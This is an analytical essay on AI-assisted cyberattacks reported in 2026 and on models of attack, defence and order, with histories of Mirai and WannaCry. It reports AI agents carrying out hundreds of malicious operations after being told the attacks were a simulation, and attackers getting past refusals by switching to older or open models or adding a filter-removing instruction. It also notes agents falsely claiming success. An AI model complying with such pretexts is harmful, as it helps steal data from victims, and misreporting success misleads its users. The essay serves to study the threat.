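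Acronis has confirmed far fewer breaches than targets. In Thailand, the agents found 489 targets at 45 universities but took data from only three of the universities. In Taipei, they obtained heart readings, ambulance video and other patient data from a fire department's system, as well as case records from the emergency dispatch service. They also collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico. Exposing medical records can do lasting harm to patients, but a count of "hundreds of organisations" is a poor measure of how many people suffered such harm.

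The operator's motive is unclear. Acronis's researchers describe the campaigns as espionage, while Cybernews presumes that the operator wanted to make money. Acronis has not established any link to a government. The operator rented computing power and used free software, but the total cost is unknown.

### Google's exploit_agent

Google's security analysts found a system called exploit_agent on another exposed server. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes the growing use of such systems as a "significant threshold".

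The system automates the code comparison that makes the patch gap dangerous. When the maker of a popular web application publishes a fix, the system compares the old and new code to look for the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it without human approval, according to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*.

Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, said an attacker had used language models to automate everything from finding a flaw to breaking in, the first such case Google had identified. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* also quotes Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, who more cautiously described a system "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in".

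Costello's description fits the public evidence better. The server held data stolen from victims, but Google has not shown that it was stolen using the system's own exploits. The operator also had scripts for guessing passwords and for exploring a network after a break-in, so the data could have come from a more ordinary attack.

Google has not named the victims or said how many there were. The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and Russian comments in the software suggest that a Russian speaker wrote or ran it. The case is good evidence that criminals are trying to automate whole attacks. It is harder to infer from it what an individual can achieve, because the operator could have been one person or a large group and the cost is unknown.

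### Does one person now do the work of a team?

Acronis concludes from BOSSAI that one person can now run a campaign that once needed a full team. This could mean that AI saves labour or that it supplies skill the attacker lacks. The evidence that it saves labour is much stronger.

Between 23 and 31 August, the operator who attacked the online shops ran 146 scans of 138 machines. The scans took 633 hours in total but finished within 195 hours, so on average more than three were running at once. Someone working 40 hours a week would need almost 16 weeks to work that long. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because a person would have given up on some of the sites much sooner, and ordinary scanning programs can also run overnight. But Sela thinks that few human attackers would have been as patient and persistent.

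SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes another criminal who worked even faster. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, built a set of agents from a programming chatbot and written instructions, and collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed technical problems without help, but the attacker had chosen the goal and prepared the instructions.

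Sela gave a much smaller estimate of the benefit in another case, in which a ransomware gang called Aur0ra used the programming assistant Cursor in attacks on at least seven companies between April and May 2026. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI*, a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, quotes his guess that the assistant made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster". At most, that would let one person do the work of one and a half people, rather than that of a team. Reuters read parts of the chat logs and could not determine how much the assistant had contributed to the break-ins.

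These estimates may differ because the attackers used different tools. Aur0ra's hackers gave orders one at a time and read the answers, so the attack could move only as fast as they worked. The online-shop operator left agents running for hours on many targets. Agents of this kind save the most labour when the same task must be repeated against many victims. An attacker who wants to break into one particular well-defended company gains less from being able to try many others.

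Even with many agents, only some attacks succeed. The online-shop operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised 27 companies, or about one company for every four projects. BOSSAI took data from one in fifteen of the Thai universities where it found targets. A low success rate may not matter much to a thief if each attempt costs $25. Like spam, crime using AI could be profitable even when almost all attempts fail.

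There is less evidence that AI turns beginners into capable hackers. The online-shop operator's prompts were short, but many used technical terms correctly and asked for a specific next step. Acronis's researchers described the system BOSSAI's operator had built as the kind many professionals try to build. Santiago Pontiroli, who leads threat research at the company, says AI is helping "capable operators" coordinate more of an attack (Acronis, 2026). The people in these cases probably knew a good deal about hacking before they used AI, though investigators know too little about them to be sure.

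The attackers also did not need brilliant new methods. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but with greater speed and scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attack in which agents took over the master keys to a victim's cloud AI systems, and found that the attacker used neither a new zero-day nor exceptional skill. The agents also wrote an 80-page report on the weaknesses they had exploited.

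An AI agent can work alone and still achieve nothing if its targets lack obvious weaknesses. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the log of an agent that received one human prompt, then listed targets, assessed their flaws and launched exploits. When its first targets looked unpromising, it searched for other software to attack, but ordinary good configuration stopped it.

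Costello thinks that government-backed hackers still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets, but that AI makes hacking easier for everyday criminals. If he is right, the first people to suffer will be those with badly maintained systems, whom criminals used to leave alone because attacking them took too much time.

### How much do refusals help?

Commercial models refused some requests in at least three of these operations. In BOSSAI, they helped build the infrastructure but refused requests to find or exploit flaws. Chinese open models also refused and warned the operator about cybercrime law. The operator turned to open-weight models on rented hardware, but these models were weaker and made many mistakes. The refusals seem to have reduced the damage but did not stop the campaign.

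The online-shop operator had less trouble. When newer models refused, an older version of Claude accepted the work, and the operator also added an instruction meant to remove the content filters in Hermes. Aur0ra's hackers told Cursor's agent that their attacks were part of a simulation, and it carried out hundreds of malicious operations, though it refused some requests. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, expects a "cat-and-mouse game" between AI companies and people trying to get around their safeguards.

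Whether a model refuses to help a criminal depends on the model, its version, the software around it and how the attacker words the request. BOSSAI's operator met resistance from Chinese models, but the online-shop operator used Chinese models for most of the scanning and break-ins. An attacker needs only one model that complies and is good enough, so a new safeguard protects people less while older models without it remain available.

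### How common are such attacks?

Case reports cannot show how many criminals use AI, or how many have tried it and found it useless. Google's assessments of how widely attackers use AI have become stronger. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that by September, Hultquist thought it safe to assume that all attackers were using AI "in some capacity" and had benefited. This is an expert's assumption, not a count, and "some capacity" could mean anything from translating an email to running a whole attack.

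Criminals in several countries have used AI against large numbers of victims. A Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, according to an Amazon investigation cited by Mexico Business News. TechRadar reports that in August 2026, attackers who probably used AI broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in the print-management software PaperCut, four days after the flaws became public. States use similar tools. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state group had used Claude Code for espionage, and the July 2026 intrusion in Taiwan was another suspected state operation.

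Later in November, after Google's report, Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency said that criminals were using autonomous agents in attack campaigns, and that these agents let "less structured attackers" work effectively and at scale. Yeni Şafak's *Italy Warns of Autonomous AI Agents in Cyberattacks* reports that the agency promised daily guidance on such campaigns. The agency has no product to sell, so its warning provides some independent evidence, but the article gives no number of attacks or victims.

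Google has announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge three to six months after its November report. Both statements can be true if current systems can attack simple, known flaws without help but still need people for harder work.

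### Why the record may mislead

Most of these cases came to light because the attackers made mistakes. The operators of BOSSAI and exploit_agent and the Aur0ra gang left servers exposed to the internet. Gambit also learned about the online-shop campaign from the operator's server. Such servers are unusually good evidence because they can contain the prompts, the agents' replies and the stolen data. But careful attackers are less likely to expose their servers, so careless ones are probably overrepresented in the known cases. More skilled attackers may have done greater damage without anyone noticing that they used AI.

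Attackers' logs can also contain exaggerated claims, because an AI agent may report that it has succeeded when it has not. Sela acknowledges that Gambit relied partly on agents' claims of success. His team compared many of these claims with stolen files and with skimmers still present on live websites, and found them accurate. It then gave some credence to claims it could not check this way, if records of the attack supported them. Sela expects the campaign was larger than the report shows, but acknowledges that the report may contain errors.

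The companies reporting the attacks have a commercial interest in doing so. Gambit tells organisations to buy security that "matches the AI speed". Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes a defence product alongside the findings about exploit_agent. Acronis sells security to the managed service providers its report particularly addresses. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* treats Anthropic's espionage case as important but complains about "security vendor hype" over AI-powered attacks. This doesn't make the cases false, but a company has little reason to publicise an AI-assisted attack that failed, or a large breach in which AI made no difference.

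Outsiders can check claims when the evidence stays public. Reuters identified six of Aur0ra's victims by reading chat data that was still online, although none of the six companies responded to its questions. Some of the shops in the September campaign told Gambit they had been attacked, but by the time of the Forbes report none had publicly confirmed the full extent. Gambit is the original source for the Mexican breach, the Aur0ra case and the online-shop campaign, so if it misjudges the role of AI, the error could affect all three.

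## Do more capable attackers make order break down?

The known AI-assisted attacks involve a few operators, so they cannot show what would happen if millions of people had the same tools. Probability theory and economic models of conflict offer some guidance.

### The arithmetic of many attackers

Suppose that *N* people are able to cause a disaster, and that each of them does so in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance of at least one disaster is

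1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If *p* is one in ten million, the chance of a disaster with a thousand capable people is about 0.01 per cent a year. With a million people it is about 9.5 per cent, and with ten million about 63 per cent. With ten million people, *p* would have to fall to about one in a billion to bring the risk down to 1 per cent a year.

Real attacks are not independent, because people imitate them and a single newly published model or flaw can help many attackers in the same month. Ten million people with this value of *p* would cause one disaster a year on average. If the disasters came in clusters of ten, averaging one cluster per decade, only about 9.5 per cent of years would have any disasters. But ten disasters at once could overwhelm hospitals, police or software engineers who could have coped with one.

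*p* would also change as *N* grew. Differences between individuals matter little, because when the probabilities are small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on their average. That average could rise if AI gave skills to violent people whom years of training would otherwise have screened out. It could fall if most new users had no interest in weapons, or if defenders took precautions after the first disaster. If *p* fell in proportion as *N* rose, the risk would not change.

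Order can also survive a disaster. Countries have lived through terrorist attacks and epidemics without their courts or markets collapsing. Whether order lasts depends partly on how people respond to the threat they pose to one another.

### When can anarchy last?

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer modelled a world in which no authority stops people from seizing one another's resources. Each actor divides its resources between production and fighting, which includes defending what it already has. A book chapter with the same title (Hirshleifer, 2009) gives gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and miners fighting claim jumpers in the California gold rush as examples. Hirshleifer argues that anarchy "is not chaos", because it can settle into a stable pattern. A free-for-all could therefore last a long time, with everyone armed and keeping roughly what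 they have.

The result depends on a number *m*, the decisiveness parameter, which measures how much extra fighting effort wins. In a common formula, which the lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* explain for two players, a player's chance of winning is

*F*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*F*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *F*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup>),

where *F*<sub>1</sub> is its own effort and *F*<sub>2</sub> its rival's. A player who spends twice as much as the other wins 59 per cent of the time if *m* is 0.5, 67 per cent if *m* is 1 and 80 per cent if *m* is 2. If the players can divide the prize, the same figures give their shares.

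Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy can last only if *m*, the decisiveness of fighting, is low enough and every actor has enough income to survive. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) puts the limit for *m* in this model at one. There is a limit because winners can use what they win in the next fight. Suppose two actors hold 51 and 49 per cent of all resources, and both always spend the same fraction on fighting. If *m* is 1.5, the larger one holds about 91 per cent after ten rounds. If *m* is 0.5, they end up almost exactly equal. Very decisive fighting therefore tends to produce a single ruler rather than a lasting free-for-all.

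A simple version of the model also gives the share of resources that equal actors spend on fighting. Let actor *i* hold a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of all resources and spend a fraction *f<sub>i</sub>* of it on fighting, so that its fighting effort is proportional to *f<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>*. In a steady state, a round of fighting leaves everyone with the same share as before. For any two actors *i* and *j*, this means that

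*s<sub>i</sub>* / *s<sub>j</sub>* = (*f<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>* / *f<sub>j</sub>s<sub>j</sub>*)<sup>*m*</sup>, and therefore *s<sub>i</sub>* / *s<sub>j</sub>* = (*f<sub>i</sub>* / *f<sub>j</sub>*)<sup>*m*/(1−*m*)</sup>.

The exponent *m*/(1 − *m*) rises from 1 when *m* is 0.5 to 9 when *m* is 0.9. It rises this quickly because a larger share supports more fighting, which wins a still larger share.

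Each actor lives on what it does not spend on fighting, which is *s<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *f<sub>i</sub>*). If it fights 1 per cent harder, its share grows by about (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*) × *m*/(1 − *m*) per cent, while the fraction it has left for production shrinks by about *f<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *f<sub>i</sub>*) per cent. It does best where the gain equals the loss. With *N* equal actors, each share is 1/*N*, so

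*f*/(1 − *f*) = [*m*/(1 − *m*)] × (*N* − 1)/*N*,

which simplifies to

*f* = *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*).

The table gives the share of its resources that each actor spends on fighting.

| Decisiveness | 2 actors | 10 actors | Very many actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| *m* = 0.9 | 82% | 89% | 90% |

The number of actors matters less than how decisive fighting is (*m*). When *m* is 0.5, going from two actors to ten raises the fighting share from a third to almost half, but adding millions more would raise it by less than three percentage points. Raising *m* to 0.9 increases the share far more. If the model is a fair guide, AI would threaten order more by making small advantages more decisive than by adding attackers. This would happen if, for example, a slightly better AI could take over every machine that a slightly worse one was protecting.

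Adding actors can still push incomes below what people need to survive. If *m* is 0.9 and ten actors divide the resources that two used to hold, each lives on about 1 per cent of the total instead of 9 per cent. The loss is smaller if the newcomers bring their own resources, in which case each actor keeps 11 per cent of what it holds, compared with 18 per cent when there were two.

Hausken gets the opposite result about decisiveness by accounting for collective-action problems within each group, whose members would often rather let others fight. Fighting and production can then coexist even when *m* is above one, though the balance is easier to upset. AI agents might remove this restraint, because a gang leader would not have to persuade them to fight.

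The simple version also assumes that all actors are equally strong. *Contest Models of War* considers two unequal nations fighting over a prize, with *m* equal to one. If the poorer nation has resources worth 1 per cent of the prize, it does best to spend them all. The richer nation does best to spend 9 per cent of the prize's value, which leaves the poorer one a 10 per cent chance of winning. Spending more would cost the richer nation more than it would gain. A large company might tolerate some attacks for the same reason, even if it could afford to prevent more.

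Hirshleifer's model omits much that matters for AI misuse. Its actors want wealth, so nobody destroys for the sake of destruction, and fighting uses up effort but damages nothing. Nobody can attack anonymously or hire a guard. The model also treats attack and defence as the same activity, whereas the owner of the candle shop can install a software patch without getting better at breaking into other shops' computers.

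### Why more effort can help attackers first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) treat attack and defence separately. They ask what happens when both sides increase their efforts together, as they might if AI made it easier for everyone to search for software flaws.

Suppose a program has *V* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them, and all the people who want to fix the program find *D* between them. If both sides search at random, the defenders have missed a fraction (*V* − *D*)/*V* of the flaws the attacker finds. The attacker can therefore expect to end up with

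*A* × (*V* − *D*)/*V*

zero-days.

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defenders each find 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 zero-days, or flaws the defenders have missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. But if each finds 90, the number drops back to 9, and if both find everything, it is zero. When neither side has searched much, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defenders have found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use.

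Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and find it in ground invasions too. An army too small to guard a whole border leaves gaps where an attacker can concentrate its forces, while a larger army can close those gaps. Partly because of cost, France did not extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

The pattern holds only if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and attackers gain almost nothing where the cover is complete. Missile defence may not work this way. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and stops 80 per cent of them. If every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles produce two hits and a hundred produce twenty. Firing many more interceptors might not help, because they would get in one another's way.

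The software example assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that dropping the second assumption helps defenders but does not change the basic pattern. For instance, if both sides use the same open-weight model, they may well find the same flaws. In a shorter version of the argument in War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe predict that defenders will eventually discover every flaw. In their paper they are more cautious, and see a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders find most flaws and do so faster than new ones appear.

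The formula is too favourable to defenders in one respect, because it treats a flaw as harmless once they know about it. But attackers can keep using the flaw during the patch gap, as the system exploit_agent was built to do. Faster discovery may hurt defenders for a while if it produces patches faster than people can install them.

The formula also assumes a single attacker. Suppose the defenders find half of the 100 flaws, and each attacker independently finds a tenth. One attacker can expect 5 zero-days, and ten attackers would have about 33 different ones between them. More attackers would bring the total closer to its limit of 50, because the defenders have found the other half. Better defence lowers this limit however many attackers there are, provided that people install the fixes.

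### Has the balance changed in the past?

Tabarrok, whose essay prompted the reply *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, doubts that new technology easily upsets the balance between attack and defence. If it did, history should contain many examples. He points to a graph of war deaths per head since 1400, which shows no long-run trend even though armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. Computing power has also become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, without hackers bringing down the economy.

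One explanation is that defenders adapt. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of long-range rifles, which let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometre away. Predicting a large rise in assassinations from this alone would have been a mistake, because his bodyguards could change how they protected him.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that the lack of a trend in war deaths is interesting, but objects that these deaths do not measure the balance and that the graph's logarithmic scale hides large variations. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which models two states, supports the first objection. When defence has a large advantage, modest forces are enough to deter an attack, so peace costs little. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. The worst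 case lies in between, where states pay for large armies and still sometimes fight large wars. Deaths could therefore rise and then fall as attack steadily became easier, so a flat graph does not prove that the balance stayed the same.

The balance has also shifted noticeably at times. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the common view that European powers failed to foresee the long, bloody stalemate of the First World War because they had not recognised how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence. War deaths are also a poor measure of how much harm one person can do. A person with an automatic rifle can kill far more people in a minute than one with a musket, but even the worst shooting would be too small to see on a graph that includes the world wars.

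The number of attacks can also stay steady while defence becomes more expensive. Bodyguards can search the buildings around a president, but ordinary people such as shopkeepers don't get this protection. Defenders also need time to adapt. Armies and bodyguards had years to adjust to better rifles, while open-weight models often trail the leading closed models by about four months. The historical record is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden collapse, but a weaker reason to expect that everyone will adapt in time.

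### Does a technology that favours attack require central control?

Some writers argue that more capable attackers do make order break down. They expect advanced AI to help people make weapons that are cheap and almost impossible to block. The threat of retaliation can restrain a few states, but among millions of people some will be irrational, mistaken or impossible to trace. They conclude that the only solution is for an authority to stop the technology from spreading, and that this authority must be stronger than everyone it restrains.

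The argument for having an authority control a technology requires both that attackers have the advantage and that a single successful attack would do intolerable damage, as with the "easy nukes" in Bostrom's vulnerable world. Anyone with a brick can break a shop window, but towns can tolerate the damage without controlling the supply of bricks. Even if an attack would be that damaging, the authority would have to act before the technology spread and be less dangerous than the attackers.

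The opposing view is that a decentralised order can last if attackers run a high enough risk of being caught. After the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, it warned that it had to be lucky only once, while she had to be lucky always. Security specialists call this imbalance the defender's dilemma. But an intruder who spends weeks inside a network faces an attacker's dilemma, because the defenders may need to notice only one mistake.

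Repeated attacks raise the attacker's overall chance of being caught. If each attack carries a 1 per cent risk of capture, someone who attacks 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of being caught.

Let *q* be the probability that an attacker is caught, *G* what he gains if he escapes and *L* what he loses if he does not. A calculating attacker goes ahead if

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*.

If *q* is 1 per cent, punishment deters an attacker only if he would lose at least 99 times what he hopes to gain. If *q* is 10 per cent, nine times is enough. A better chance of earning an honest living also helps deter him, because it reduces what he gains by attacking and gives him more to lose. None of this requires a single ruler, since employers, banks and trading partners can refuse to deal with a known attacker.

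Attackers can escape punishment even when their attacks are detected. Gambit, for example, read the online-shop operator's prompts but has not identified the operator. Suppose that victims notice half of all attacks, investigators identify the attacker in a tenth of those cases, and the police can reach a fifth of the people identified, because the others live in countries that will not arrest them. The risk of punishment for each attack is then only 1 per cent.

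Decentralised enforcement also becomes harder as groups grow. An article on the economics website Econlib (2007) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's case studies of shared resources. She found that communities could enforce their own rules when membership was fixed and the area had clear limits, because people could see who was cheating and punish them. The article contrasts these communities with an imagined world of millions of pirates who can easily switch ships. Online criminals are more like the pirates, because they can change names and servers within hours. Mutual disarmament would not hold without enforcement either. As *Contest Models of War* points out, if one side makes no effort, the other can take almost the whole prize with very little.

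Some attackers do not care whether they are caught. Suppose that ten million capable people cause an average of one disaster a year, and that people who fear punishment account for nine-tenths of the danger. Even perfect deterrence would leave an average of one disaster every ten years, or about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. Most countries could tolerate that if each disaster cost a company a week's business, but not if each killed a million people. They would then have to rely on preventing the attacks or protecting people against them instead of on deterrence.

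The risk of capture therefore protects people better against theft and extortion, which criminals usually repeat and most victims survive, than against a weapon that has to work only once. The case for central control of such a weapon is much stronger, but it still requires that there be no affordable way to protect the victims.

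## Why has an internet where anyone can attack anyone not collapsed?

The internet already meets much of the definition of a free-for-all. Distance protects nobody online, since a program in one country can try to log in to machines all over the world within hours. Victims rarely learn who attacked them, and their police cannot reach many of the attackers. Attack tools are files, so copying them is free.

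Most people online still come to little harm, even though they take few precautions. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain this in "Where Do All the Attacks Go?", a chapter of *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (Schneier, 2013). In a survey they cite, 90 per cent of people reused passwords across accounts and 14 per cent had never changed their banking password. Yet estimates from the same period suggest that fewer than 5 per cent of users had an account hijacked each year.

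### Attacks must pay on average

Security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, which is good advice mainly for the few people whom a determined enemy has singled out. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that even if there were two million online criminals, the two billion internet users of the time would outnumber them a thousand to one. A thief who wants to reach millions of people cannot study each of them, so he tries one method on everybody and bears the cost of every failure.

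In its simplest form, the condition for a profitable attack is

*pG* > *c*,

where *p* is the share of targets from whom the thief gets money, *G* is his average gain from each of them, and *c* is his average cost per target, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The version that Florêncio and Herley use allows for differences between people:

(1 − *b*) × (*p*<sub>1</sub>*G*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*G*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>N</sub>G<sub>N</sub>*) > *C*(*N*).

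Here *b* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft, and *C*(*N*) is the total cost of attacking *N* people. Everyone's precautions enter the same sum, so careful people protect careless ones by making the whole attack unprofitable.

Suppose one bank customer in a hundred uses their dog's name as the password to an account holding $100. Suppose also that a program can find the dog's name for one person in a hundred and the bank username for one in a hundred. If these three things are unrelated, a thief gets into one account for every million people he tries, and earns a hundredth of a cent per person. If a hundred thieves use the same method, they all find the same account, and each earns on average a ten-thousandth of a cent per person.

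The thief would do much better if he knew in advance whom to attack, but profitable victims are hard to identify when they are rare. Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and that the thief needs to succeed once in every 20 attempts. The thief must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among others. Even a mammogram, which doctors have spent decades refining, gives a positive result only about 14 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it.

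### How cheap AI labour could change the result

Suppose an attack succeeds against 0.2 per cent of targets and brings in $200 each time. If each attempt takes a dollar's worth of someone's time, attacking a million people earns $400,000 from 2,000 victims but costs $1 million, so a thief looking for profit wouldn't do it. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to 10 cents, the same attack costs $100,000 and makes a profit of $300,000, even though the victims are no more vulnerable than before.

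The success rate needed to break even falls from 0.5 per cent to 0.05 per cent, so an attack that was unprofitable because most people were careful can become profitable even if they stay just as careful.

AI would most change attacks that need work on each victim. Herley distinguishes these from scalable attacks such as spam, whose total cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked. One of his labour-intensive examples is the "Stuck in London" scam, in which a thief takes over someone's account and begs their friends for money. The thief has to answer the friends' questions, and a language model can now do that. It could also read what people post online and guess who is worth attacking.

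Some attacks would remain unprofitable. The lowest price at which Google found criminals reselling stolen AI access was 10 cents per million tokens. At that price, a hundredth of a cent buys about a thousand tokens, which might be enough to read a short web page and guess a dog's name. With a hundred rivals, the thief could afford only ten tokens per person.

A thief who gets into a bank account also has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits these thefts more than the supply of passwords does, which would explain why stolen bank credentials sell for a tiny fraction of the balance in the account. AI makes passwords easier to steal, but it is less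 clear that it makes mules easier to find. Even the operator who stole card details from online shops in 2026 may not have turned them into money.

### Cheaper defence and rival attackers

In the example, the thief earns 40 cents per target and spends 10. If banks blocked three-quarters of the thefts, he would only break even. Three convincing decoys for every real target would have the same effect if attacking a decoy cost him as much as attacking a real person. Herley suggested creating phantom bank accounts and answering scam emails to waste criminals' time. Both once took much human work, and AI makes them cheaper too.

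Competition also reduces profits. If four equally skilled thieves find the same victims, each earns an average of 10 cents per target and again only breaks even. The average is the same whether they share the money or the first to arrive takes it all. Different attackers do sometimes hit the same victims. Florêncio and Herley cite a study in which 72 per cent of computers infected with a spyware program called eZula had at least one other infection.

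But competition among thieves does little to help the victims, who lose their money whether one thief finds them or four do. If the cost of an attack fell to a cent per target, as many as 40 thieves could share the same victims before their profits disappeared. Cheap attacks may therefore attract more criminals without making any of them rich.

This reasoning applies only to attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley leave out those who seek revenge or fame or want to harm a particular person, and they note that a vandal can destroy far more than he gains. The histories of two leaked attack tools show how much these exceptions matter.

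### Mirai

In the summer of 2016, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman built a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. All three were Americans aged about 20. Jha was a student at Rutgers University and had been attacking it since 2014, sometimes keeping its coursework portal offline for days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*.

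The Mirai botnet took over home routers, security cameras and similar devices. It scanned the internet at random and tried to log in with 64 common factory-set username and password combinations, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. It began spreading on 1 August and at first doubled in size every 76 minutes. By the end of the day it had infected over 65,000 devices, and at its peak it had more than 600,000. Its operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it stops working. One such attack kept security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for nearly four days, according to Krebs on Security (2018).

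Jha then posted the source code on a criminal forum at the end of September. Bursztein and his colleagues later found 33 separate groups of control servers, though some people probably ran more than one group.

The copycats did more damage than the inventors. On 21 October 2016, a group that included a juvenile tried to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. The attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and Netflix unreachable or unreliable for several hours. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*.

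The next month, Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, released a version that also used a flaw in routers. He wanted to control the routers quietly, but a bug in his program knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. He also admitted taking $10,000 from a Liberian internet provider to attack its competitor Lonestar, which suffered 616 attacks in all.

Competition limited the copycats to some extent. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how different versions of Mirai fought over the same devices, and few grew large enough to take down a major website. But the paper also warns that even a novice's methods can capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets.

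The police eventually caught the main figures. Jha, White and Norman each received five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and had to pay $127,000 in restitution. Their sentences reflected their extensive help to the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers' Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*. A German court gave Kaye an 18-month suspended sentence. Despite the arrests, other criminals were still using versions of the code in 2018. Bursztein proposes that manufacturers stop shipping devices with standard passwords and design the devices to update themselves.

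### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue, a much more sophisticated tool, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Security researchers generally attribute it to the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch.

On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers. It encrypted their files and demanded $300 to restore them. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped most of the spread on the first day, largely by luck. He noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered it to study the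 traffic. New copies shut down once they could reach the address. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, which carried it into the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. It used EternalBlue but also stole passwords from infected machines, which let it reach computers whose owners had installed the patch. It demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

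NotPetya had no kill switch like WannaCry's, but it did most of its damage within hours and spread mainly inside the networks it had entered, so the outbreak soon ended. Some victims needed weeks to recover.

According to these governments, therefore, the worst harm from EternalBlue came from states and not from the many individuals who could also download it. Individuals did use it. Harpaz and Goldberg (2019), who tracked attacks on servers, found versions of the exploit in "practically all languages". They list processing power, bandwidth and storage among the things that attract attackers to servers, and a criminal who wants to use these has good reason to keep the machine running. The need for profit restrains thieves in this way, but it did not restrain the makers of NotPetya, and it would not restrain a government at war or someone who simply wants to destroy.

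Both attacks also show how much security depends on owners installing fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. Owners had almost two months to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry, and more than three before NotPetya. Systems such as exploit_agent could leave them far less time.

### Why ransomware became a business

WannaCry was a poor way to make money. It collected only about $140,000, or less than a dollar per infected computer. Its operators had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, and security experts advised against paying.

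Ransom, however, gives thieves a way to turn access into money. The owner wants the files back, so the thief doesn't need to find another buyer. The owner can pay in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. Herley noted that ransomware works best against people without good backups. Since about 2019, gangs have got around backups by copying the files before encrypting them and threatening to publish the copies.

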